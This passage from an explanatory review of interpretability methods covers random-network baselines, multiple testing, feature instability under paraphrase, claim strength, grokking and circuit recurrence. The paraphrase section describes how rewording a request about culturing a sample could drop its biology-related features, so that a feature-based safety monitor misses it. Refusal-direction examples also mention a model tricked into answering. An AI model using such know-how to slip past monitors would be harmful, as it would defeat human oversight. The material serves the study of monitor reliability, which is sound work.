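The most direct response to the theorem is to limit φ. Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear functions when there is reason to think the relevant features are directions. The dilemma in their title is that some features may not be directions, and a linear φ would miss them, but allowing more complicated functions brings back the risk that the fit comes from φ rather than from the model.

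Even a linear φ can mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show with a thought experiment. Take a model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing. With invented numbers, write the activations as (gender, number), and let the model choose "are" whenever the second value is positive:

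- "The man next to the counter": (−3, −1), so "is"
- "The woman next to the counter": (3, −1), so "is"

We can now swap only the part of the activation along the diagonal between the two axes. This part is the average of the two values, which is −2 for the man and 1 for the woman. Putting the woman's value into the man's sentence adds 3 to both entries, giving (0, 2), and the model switches to "are". The experiment seems to show that the subject's gender controls the verb, but the gender neuron affects nothing in normal use, and the swap itself connected two unrelated directions. The team also found such "parasite features" in real models, for verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear functions only slightly more flexible than rotations.

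Another response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The experiments with names offer some support for this. For the 410-million-weight model, an eight-layer φ worked at every stage of training, and even before training began. Simpler ones worked only later, and a linear φ came close to perfect only for the fully trained model. How complicated φ has to be is therefore some evidence of what the model has learned. But there is no rule for how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Méloux and colleagues add that simplicity did not single out one explanation even in their tiny networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

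Testing on new inputs is more promising. When the 2025 experiments trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy collapsed because φ had memorised what to do with familiar names such as Juana and Kristi. The new inputs have to differ in a way that matters, though, since the same kind of φ had passed tests on new sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights. Geiger and colleagues also want to judge such mappings by generalisation and prediction.

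Researchers can also make narrower claims. "These are the heads that recall facts" may have no single right answer, but "some set of two heads is enough" can be true however many such sets there are. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out when a limited number of experiments can settle a claim of this kind. Let D be the average amount of evidence that one experiment provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, and let α be the accepted risk of error. Then

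average number of experiments needed ≥ log(1/α) / D

With a 5 per cent risk and D = 0.1, at least 30 experiments are needed. If D is 0, as it is when the two XOR procedures are compared by their outputs, no number of experiments is enough. He and his colleagues applied the method to seven language models of up to 7.6 billion weights and established 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that they had written down in advance. For example, of two models that recalled a set of facts perfectly, one needed exactly two heads to do so and the other exactly three, by the team's criterion for carrying the answer.

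Finally, we could accept several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this example and allow that an explanation may only need to predict and control behaviour. Paulo and Belrose similarly consider autoencoder features a useful way of dividing up the activations, and don't claim that these are the features the model "truly" uses. An engineer who wants to change one answer can use either of two explanations if both predict the effect of the change.

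Missing features matter more for safety. Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and then check, for instance, that it will never lie. That requires a complete list, which a single training run does not provide, since one autoencoder can lack features that appear in the next.

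## How can a real mechanism be told from an artefact of the method?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested a great many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

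*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks whose weights are still random. These networks can't contain a learned mechanism, yet probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of them. For example, the flexible mapping that Sutter and colleagues fitted to models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy.

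### Testing many features at once

In a simple demonstration, the salmon paper replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers, then ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. In each layer, the paper took the main directions along which the activations varied and tested whether any correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some did, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

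At that threshold, an irrelevant feature passes the test one time in 20. A researcher who tests 10,000 irrelevant features should therefore expect

10,000 × 0.05 = 500

false findings. Having some real features among them doesn't help much. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 are relevant and the test detects 80 of those. The other 9,900 produce about 495 false findings, so 86 per cent of the features on the resulting list are false.

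The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a feature would need p < 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at 5 per cent or less but misses many weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. Either works only if the researcher counts every test. Someone who tries a single feature in 12 layers, with five sets of prompts and three measures of success, has made 180 tests, and about nine would pass an uncorrected 5 per cent threshold by chance.

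### What an untrained network already contains

A correction for multiple tests would remove the false correlations in the random BERT. But a probe trained on the random network's activations could also tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance, and the correction would not remove that result, because the accuracy is real. Every token has its own vector, even in an untrained network, and random layers scramble the vector for "terrible" without erasing it, so a probe can learn to recognise it.

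For this reason, the paper recommends comparing a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

One experiment compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't clearly beat the probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, clearly beat those on the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but a probe's success there doesn't show that the model computed it, because much of it was available from the words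 themselves.

A third experiment shows that a claim can survive the comparison. It tested how well a probe on Pythia-160m could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers after them. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, compared with 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the token vectors, and by the end of the model they did clearly better than the random layers. The trained layers therefore add something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

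*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with sparse autoencoders. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Across a wide range of Pythia models and several ways of randomising them, autoencoders for random models often scored about as well as those for trained models, both on these descriptions and on reconstructing the activations. A high score therefore can't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random models. They also recommend measuring how abstract each feature is, because responding to many ways of expressing the same idea probably requires learning, unlike responding to a single word.

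With 100 random networks, p can't fall below 1/101. To test 10,000 features this way and meet the Bonferroni threshold, you would need 199,999 random networks. It is easier to repeat the whole search on each random network, record the highest feature score each time, and compare the trained network's highest score with those.

### When a paraphrase changes the explanation

A feature can pass these tests and still misrepresent what the model is doing, because it belongs to a replacement network that only approximates the model. Ladner and Althoff tested whether features stay active when someone rewords a sentence. They collected 1,000 sentences and chose a word with several senses in each. In a minor paraphrase, they replaced one earlier word with a synonym. In a medium one, they replaced all the earlier content words, and in a major one, a language model rewrote the sentence around the chosen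 word. They then compared the 20 most active features at that word before and after the change:

overlap = features on both lists / features on either list

Two lists that share 10 of their 20 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. These are the averages across layers:

| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
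| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

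For GPT-2's autoencoder, an overlap of 0.37 means roughly 11 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 means fewer than five did. Ladner and Althoff also report falls of 73 and 95 per cent, but those come from the worst layer of that one autoencoder.

The figures describe a worst case. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the lowest and highest value that each number in the activation vector took across the paraphrases. They then searched between those limits for the combination that changed the features most. If one paraphrase gives (0, 0) and another gives (1, 1), the search may settle on (0, 1), even if no actual sentence produces it. Real paraphrases probably change fewer features than the table suggests, but the search may also have missed combinations that change the features even more.

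The main example is a request to explain how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight most active features had labels related to biology, such as cell processes and mould growth. The search found activations for which all four dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features could then miss the request.

Ladner and Althoff point out that the model itself may process the reworded sentence differently. GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases, and in those cases a faithful set of features should change too. The overlap alone can't show whether the model or its replacement is unstable.

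They therefore also calculated an upper limit on how far the replacement could differ from the model anywhere in the searched region. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders to reduce this limit cut it by about 90 per cent, and the autoencoder then used about 14 features at a time instead of 74. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to stay in place. They attribute the remaining instability to GPT-2, because the retrained autoencoder followed it much more closely. Part of the original problem was therefore an artefact, and the rest probably came from GPT-2 itself.

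### Matching the claim to the evidence

Researchers can also claim more than a sound experiment supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence into three kinds using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

Observational evidence shows that two things go together. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, the layer contains information about refusal. It doesn't follow that the layer produces the refusal, since an earlier layer could influence both those activations and the refusal.

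Interventional evidence comes from changing something and observing the effect. If replacing certain activations changes how often the model refuses, those activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. But other parts of the model might have the same effect, so these activations may not be the only refusal mechanism, and the result may not hold for new kinds of prompt.

Counterfactual evidence concerns a particular case, such as whether a model that was tricked into answering a dangerous question would have refused the same prompt if one activation had been different. Anyone with the weights can run the prompt again with that activation changed, but the answer can depend on what else stays fixed. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the number of attention heads that Kamath and colleagues had to alter depended on whether they froze the others. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual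 claim is incomplete until researchers say which parts they are holding constant.

Researchers can claim too much in several common ways. A direction that makes a model refuse more often when added to its activations may not represent refusal. It might combine several concepts or work by a route that the model never normally uses. Similarly, a feature labelled "honesty" may respond to formality if all the honest texts in the comparison are also formal.

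Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5 per cent used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method allows. The figure fell to 47 per cent when they excused claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit". A language model did the main coding, and when the same model repeated the task with fixed instructions, it flagged about 42 per cent. Seven models agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was. The categories are also inconsistent, since "encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim in the codebook but as an observational one in the paper's checklist for researchers. The exact share is therefore uncertain, and Joshi and colleagues stress that it does not measure how many findings are wrong. For example, several groups had replicated the results of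 one of the strongly worded papers.

Experiments also rest on assumptions that papers may not mention. Patching, for example, assumes that the inserted activation works through the model's usual route and doesn't open one that is normally inactive. The "parasite features" that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found violate this assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers and found none with a section setting out such assumptions. Six discussed some of them, and four mentioned none. Five papers offered a score, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, as support for a causal claim without stating what had to be true for the score to support it. Three more did so in part.

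Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in the field. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders and again found no section dedicated to the assumptions, but the coders used only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had one. It also matters less whether the assumptions have their own section than whether they are stated at all. The eight papers that fully or partly substitute a score for the assumptions are better evidence of a problem than the missing sections.

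### Testing methods on systems we understand

Researchers can run a method on random networks to check whether it finds mechanisms where none exist. They also need to test it on a system whose workings they already know, because random networks can't show whether it finds the right mechanism when there is one.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether popular methods from neuroscience would lead to the textbook explanation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses its registers and arithmetic unit to carry it out. Jonas and Kording used a simulation accurate to each of the chip's 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

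"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of a circuit that adds two digits, and one game happens to depend on that job when the others don't. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in neurons might wrongly conclude that some were specialised for Donkey Kong.

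Another method sorted the transistors into several types by their wiring, although the chip has only one physical type. The data were complete and the methods found real patterns, but those patterns did not explain how the chip processes instructions. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. Similarly, an attention head that a language model needs for questions about capitals, but not for a few other tasks, isn't necessarily a "capitals head".

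A microprocessor differs from a neural network in many ways, so a method that fails on one might still work on the other. Neural networks with known mechanisms make a fairer test, and researchers can build very small ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two internal units, A and B. Both copy the input, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose we test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. A alone still gives the correct output, and so does B alone, so this test can't detect that the network uses both. If we instead set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but someone who thought that only B mattered would predict 0. Setting B to 1 in the same way rules out the idea that only A matters.

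Larger tests also check methods on models where the answer is known. Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held the personal details they had planted, so they could show that existing unlearning methods were barely better than chance at finding those weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a single copying mechanism in each Pythia model. This result was more informative because their tests had detected both mechanisms in small transformers built to have two.

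Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns against testing methods only on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Researchers who know the answer may unknowingly steer the analysis towards it, and then credit the method. Networks that people design also tend to have tidy mechanisms, so a method that works on them may not work on the untidy mechanisms that training produces. Lindsay recommends applying methods to trained networks whose mechanisms nobody knows, and judging each method by whether its explanations correctly predict the results of new experiments.

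### A protocol for testing a proposed mechanism

Suppose a researcher has found a direction in a model's activations and believes that it makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The following steps would test the claim:

1. List rival hypotheses. The direction might instead respond to alarming words. "How do I kill a frozen program?" contains one but is harmless, so the two hypotheses predict different activations.
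2. Set thresholds before the main experiment. For example, removing the direction must at least halve the refusal rate while changing accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than two points. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for a small transformer that keeps track of nested brackets. The mismatch between its predictions and the proposed algorithm's came out at 1.74 times the limit, so McCann had to report a near miss. Two other tests passed almost perfectly, but McCann admits that the mathematics guaranteed this. A threshold is useful only if the explanation could fail to meet it.
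3. Repeat the whole procedure on random networks, including the search for the best layer and direction. Twenty are enough for p to fall just below 0.05. A random network can't refuse anything, so this tests only whether the direction separates dangerous prompts from harmless ones. To test its effect on refusals, the researcher can add random directions of the same length to the trained model.
4. Use unseen inputs that differ in a relevant way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat data and that failed on text from the web. They also imagine a translation model whose training examples mention only male doctors. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to men would look identical until someone tested a female doctor or a male nurse.
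5. Predict the effects of interventions, including their size and what should stay the same. A specific result, such as the change from 1995 to 1998 when Lindsey and colleagues swapped one of Claude's addition features for another, is more convincing than a general loss of performance.
6. Replicate the result with new prompts, a new random seed and, if the claim is meant to be general, another model. It is best to check that the finding still works, not just that it looks similar. By a common measure of similarity, McCann matched 98 per cent of features between autoencoders for separately trained models. Yet an autoencoder from one model reconstructed the other's activations less accurately than a constant guess would have.

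Much of this protocol takes little computation, because shuffling the labels, randomising part of a model or rotating its activations doesn't require retraining the model. Even if an explanation passes every step, another might do equally well, since the protocol can exclude only the alternatives that someone has thought to test.

### How much of this does exploratory work need?

Few studies could do all of this, and the researchers who propose such standards don't expect it. Joshi and colleagues write that their checklist should not discourage exploratory work, and the salmon paper exempts research meant to generate hypotheses. Someone who has just noticed an odd feature can't yet list rival explanations for it or set sensible thresholds. Publishing the finding early lets others do so, provided that the paper claims only what it has established. A claim such as "This direction separates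 the prompts that the model refused from those it answered" needs only modest evidence.

The exemption becomes a problem when the prompts that suggested a hypothesis also serve as the evidence for it. A researcher can avoid this by setting aside half the prompts before exploring.

Engineers may care more about whether a feature is useful than about whether it belongs to a real mechanism. A filter that catches 90 per cent of dangerous requests is useful however it works. But the engineer should still check whether a probe on a network with random weights, or a list of alarming words, would catch as many.

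## Can training explain why mechanisms form and whether they recur?

Testing a circuit well in one trained model doesn't explain why training produced that circuit when another might have worked as well, or show whether a model trained from different random starting weights has it too. Anyone who wants to reuse a safety monitor on next year's model needs to know whether the circuit recurs, and knowing why it formed would help. The best-understood case is the small transformer that learned to add on a clock face, because researchers have worked out both its method and how the method developed.

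### How a network learned clock arithmetic

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it fairly suddenly began to get nearly all the others right too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

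The finished network places the numbers on a circle. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the attention and feed-forward layers do with standard identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

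The last step gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. On an ordinary clock, 10 + 3 is 300 degrees plus 90 degrees, or 390. The answer 1 is at 30 degrees, so it scores cos 360° = 1. The answer 2 scores cos 330° = 0.87, and 7 scores −1.

With 113 hours, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one for a single value of k. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, but for k = 35 the same answer scores −0.99. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called its key frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the output, the predictions got much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

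### What changed before the jump

After identifying the network's five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured two further losses throughout training. The restricted loss shows how well the network does when its output keeps only those frequencies, and the excluded loss shows how well it does on the training sums without them. Memorised answers don't depend on particular frequencies, so removing these five does little harm until the network starts to rely on the clock method.

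For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the answers to the training sums. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means that the clock method was gradually replacing the memorised answers, even though the ordinary losses on training sums and new sums hardly moved. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost what remained of the memorised answers, and only then did its accuracy on new sums jump to near-perfect.

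Training kept changing the network after it got every training sum right because the researchers used weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The clock method gets the same sums right with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never progressed from memorising to solving new sums. With enough training sums, performance on old and new sums improved together, with no delay.

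This explains why the clock method formed, but it couldn't have warned anyone in advance. The two measures require the frequencies of the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, partly fills this gap. A clock with more hours has more frequencies that the network could use, and in Schiffman's model of training each of them speeds up the move to the general method. For large clocks, this gives

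delay ≈ constant / (weight decay × number of hours)

In experiments, the delay was proportional to weight decay to the power −0.95, close to the predicted −1. The theory also implies that the jump never happens below a certain number of hours. The fitted threshold was about 21, and networks with 11, 13 or 17 hours had not made the jump after 50,000 steps. Two constants must be fitted to experiments, so the formula predicts how the delay changes with the settings better than it predicts the delay for a completely new network.

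*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the particular frequencies a network settles on to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a head start.

### One task, several algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on a 59-hour clock and found a second method. They had fixed the attention in some networks so that it treated both numbers alike, which meant that it could no longer help to multiply. These networks seemed to average the positions of the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock, 10 and 2, 11 and 1, and 8 and 4 all add up to 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from 12 to 6. Every other total has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line that the midpoint is on. The lines cut the circle into slices, hence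 "Pizza". The score for an answer is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza formula differs from the Clock formula in its first factor, which is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 9 and 3 or 10 and 4, whose midpoints all fall at the centre. A Pizza network was right 33 per cent of the time with only one of its circles and 91 per cent of the time with three. For each circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula accounted for about 75 per cent.

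Zhong and colleagues then made the attention gradually more flexible and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more flexible attention to switch. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

Other researchers dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined hundreds of networks, grouping the neurons by frequency. They found the same disc-shaped pattern in both kinds of network, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and concluded that the Clock method as originally described doesn't arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders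 after division by several smaller numbers.

Some differences remain on this account. The comparison detected a small difference between the two kinds, and networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a ring-shaped surface. The disc is a flattened version of that surface. Whether all these networks "use the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail one includes in the algorithm.

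Sorting is a clearer case because the two methods lead to different behaviour. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, and all of them learned to do it. But when the researchers removed the second layer's attention step, some networks still sorted perfectly while the others failed almost completely. Only the networks that relied on both layers could sort much longer lists.

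Longer lists contain more numbers that are close together. The networks that used only one attention step failed on runs of consecutive numbers even in short lists, but such runs are so rare in random lists of 16 that the failure hardly ever showed. The more complex method isn't always better, because on the related task of finding the smallest number, the networks that used one attention step did better on long lists.

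The size of the random starting weights largely determined which of the two methods a network learned. When both layers had a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 networks used both attention steps. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 made all of them use both steps, while raising only the first layer's scale to 0.012 made none do so. This is good evidence that the starting weights cause the outcome. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest this happens because the layer with larger weights learns first, which is plausible but not established.

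Training data can also influence which mechanism forms. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) reports that more varied data leads a transformer to form an induction head instead of a shortcut that fails on new cases. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), small transformers trained on between 8 and 1,024 different tasks behaved like one of four ideal predictors, two of which memorise and two of which generalise.

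### Do language models share circuits?

Researchers can't practically train a large language model a hundred times to see which circuits recur, but they can compare copies saved during one training run, and models of different sizes or from different companies.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a model of 160 million weights, one attention head began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over. The steps stayed much the same. Some heads detected the repeated name, others passed this information on, and a third group copied the other name. Each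 step also scored fairly high on measures of its importance in the larger models, although the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the others used.

These models all had the same designers and training data, and Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only this task. They think results might differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

Whether a mechanism recurs also depends on the size of the parts being compared, even within a single model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different inputs to the same task. The median reuse of whole components, such as attention heads, was 78 or 89 per cent, depending on the method used to find the circuits. For individual neurons, it was about 4 per cent.

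Schiffman looks for directions in a model's activations that could recur across models even if the heads and neurons don't. His method finds a small set of directions that is both sufficient and necessary for a task. He applied it to six models from four families: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In all six, a single direction in the later layers largely determined whether the model chose a singular or a plural verb. For "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the activation along this direction reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Sentences' positions along each model's direction correlated between models at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family, and at 0.62 to 0.94 across families.

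This is not very surprising, because any model that chooses verbs correctly has to carry information about grammatical number to its last layers, and the method uses the model's preference between verbs to find the direction. Two models could share this direction and still identify the subject in quite different ways.

The task with John and Mary is a better test because it has an intermediate step. Schiffman fitted a formula that predicts how a change in the activations at the repeated name alters those at the end of the sentence. A formula fitted to the same model explained 77 per cent of the resulting change on average. A formula fitted to another model explained 60 per cent after the two models' activations were aligned, and shuffling the alignment reduced this to zero. So part of the route from the repeated name to the answer seems to recur across model families, at least for a short,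 artificial kind of sentence.

### A mechanics of learning

Results like these would be easier to interpret with a general theory of what training produces. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that one is emerging, and call it learning mechanics. They give five lines of evidence:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, networks without any non-linear steps learn the strongest patterns in their data first, and ordinary networks often learn simple patterns first too.
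2. The mathematics gets simpler if one imagines infinitely many neurons per layer. Such networks either hardly change their internal activations during training or adapt them to the data, depending on how one scales the starting weights.
3. Some overall quantities, such as the loss, follow simple laws.
4. Theory can separate the effects of different training settings. With the right scaling, the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for a narrow network is also close to the best for a much wider one, so engineers can find it cheaply.
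5. Different networks and datasets show similar patterns, including similarities between the representations that separately trained models learn.

They also require the theory to be fundamental (derived from the training procedure itself), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble (explicit about where it stops working). Several of these requirements would also apply to an explanation of a single circuit, but a theory could meet all seven without identifying the parts of a particular model or how they affect one another.

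One of the theory's successes concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Take a single weight x with loss sx²/2, where s is the sharpness. With learning rate η, one training step gives

new x = x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x overshoots zero but gets closer to it. If s is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x moves further away. The boundary is at s = 2/η, here 20. In experiments with three kinds of image-recognition network, the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed close to it. The single-weight example predicts this value but doesn't explain why the sharpness stays there instead of training breaking down. A fuller calculation shows that overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

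The result holds for training in which every step uses all the data, but theorists haven't fully extended it to the methods that companies use for language models. They also have no quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises.

### What the theory cannot yet derive

The best-known laws in the field are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation spent on training. For size, they have roughly the form

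loss ∝ (number of weights)^(−α)

If the exponent α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have about 79 per cent of the smaller model's loss. Companies can measure the exponent on small models and use it to plan large ones. Simon and colleagues mention recent progress in calculating it in advance, but say nobody can yet do so reliably for realistic data and architectures. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions along which the data vary, superposition, and a mixture of common and rare skills in the training text.

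A scaling law therefore describes a regularity without explaining the mechanism behind it, like the statement that metals expand when heated with no account of their atoms. Even a theory that predicted the exponents might not predict which circuits form. Gatmiry and colleagues trained all their sorting networks to a loss near zero, and the networks still used two different methods.

The theory also lacks a formal definition of a feature. Researchers agree that a network learns features only if its internal activations for a given input change during training. This condition is much weaker than the claim that a particular direction represents French text.

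The missing definition matters for the division of labour that Simon and colleagues propose. They see learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology, with a psychology of models' behaviour above both. Researchers in learning mechanics would work out why mechanisms form and when common assumptions hold, for instance that features are directions or that circuits occupy only part of a model. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena to explain, as they did with induction heads and clock arithmetic. This exchange already works for small networks, but for a feature such as "this text is in French", the two groups don't yet have a shared object to study.

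### Are the objections answered?

Simon and colleagues reply to several objections, including the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They answer that large, successful networks are recent, experiments are quick, and many more people now work on the problem. These are fair reasons not to treat past failure as decisive, but they don't show that a theory exists.

Another objection is that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a language model. The reply is that partial theories already help, for example in choosing learning rates for large models. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it is weaker support for the prediction in the paper's title, because useful partial results might never combine into the single picture that the paper's own criteria require.

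Some sceptics expect AI to understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will remain involved, though that forecast could soon be outdated. Their stronger reply is that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow, even if an AI discovers it.

The most serious objection to learning mechanics may be that the field needs a theory of data instead. Its proponents accept that the field needs one as well, and include it in their programme. But this makes the task much larger, because a theory of what language models learn would then have to describe the structure of human writing. Proponents expect learning mechanics to be able to settle its main open questions, including the scaling exponents, within the next decade. The exponents are probably the clearest test, since anyone can compare a predicted number with a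 measured one.

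## What can behavioural experiments establish without looking inside?

An experimenter could distinguish Gatmiry and colleagues' two kinds of sorting network without looking inside them, by giving them longer lists. Outsiders often have to rely on behavioural tests like this because the companies with the strongest models keep the weights private and only let people send prompts and read the answers.

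An average score rarely shows which procedure a model used. Suppose a test contains 100 messages in a simple code, 90 of them in its most common version. A model that had memorised only that version would score 90 per cent, and so would a model that applied the general rule but got one message in ten wrong. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change something that affects only one procedure, such as how common the version is, and keep everything else the same.

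### A prediction from next-word training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding moves every letter back by the same amount, whatever the message is about.

They nevertheless expected language models to do better when the decoded message was a likely sentence. A model trained to predict text should favour the answer that is most probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

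P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

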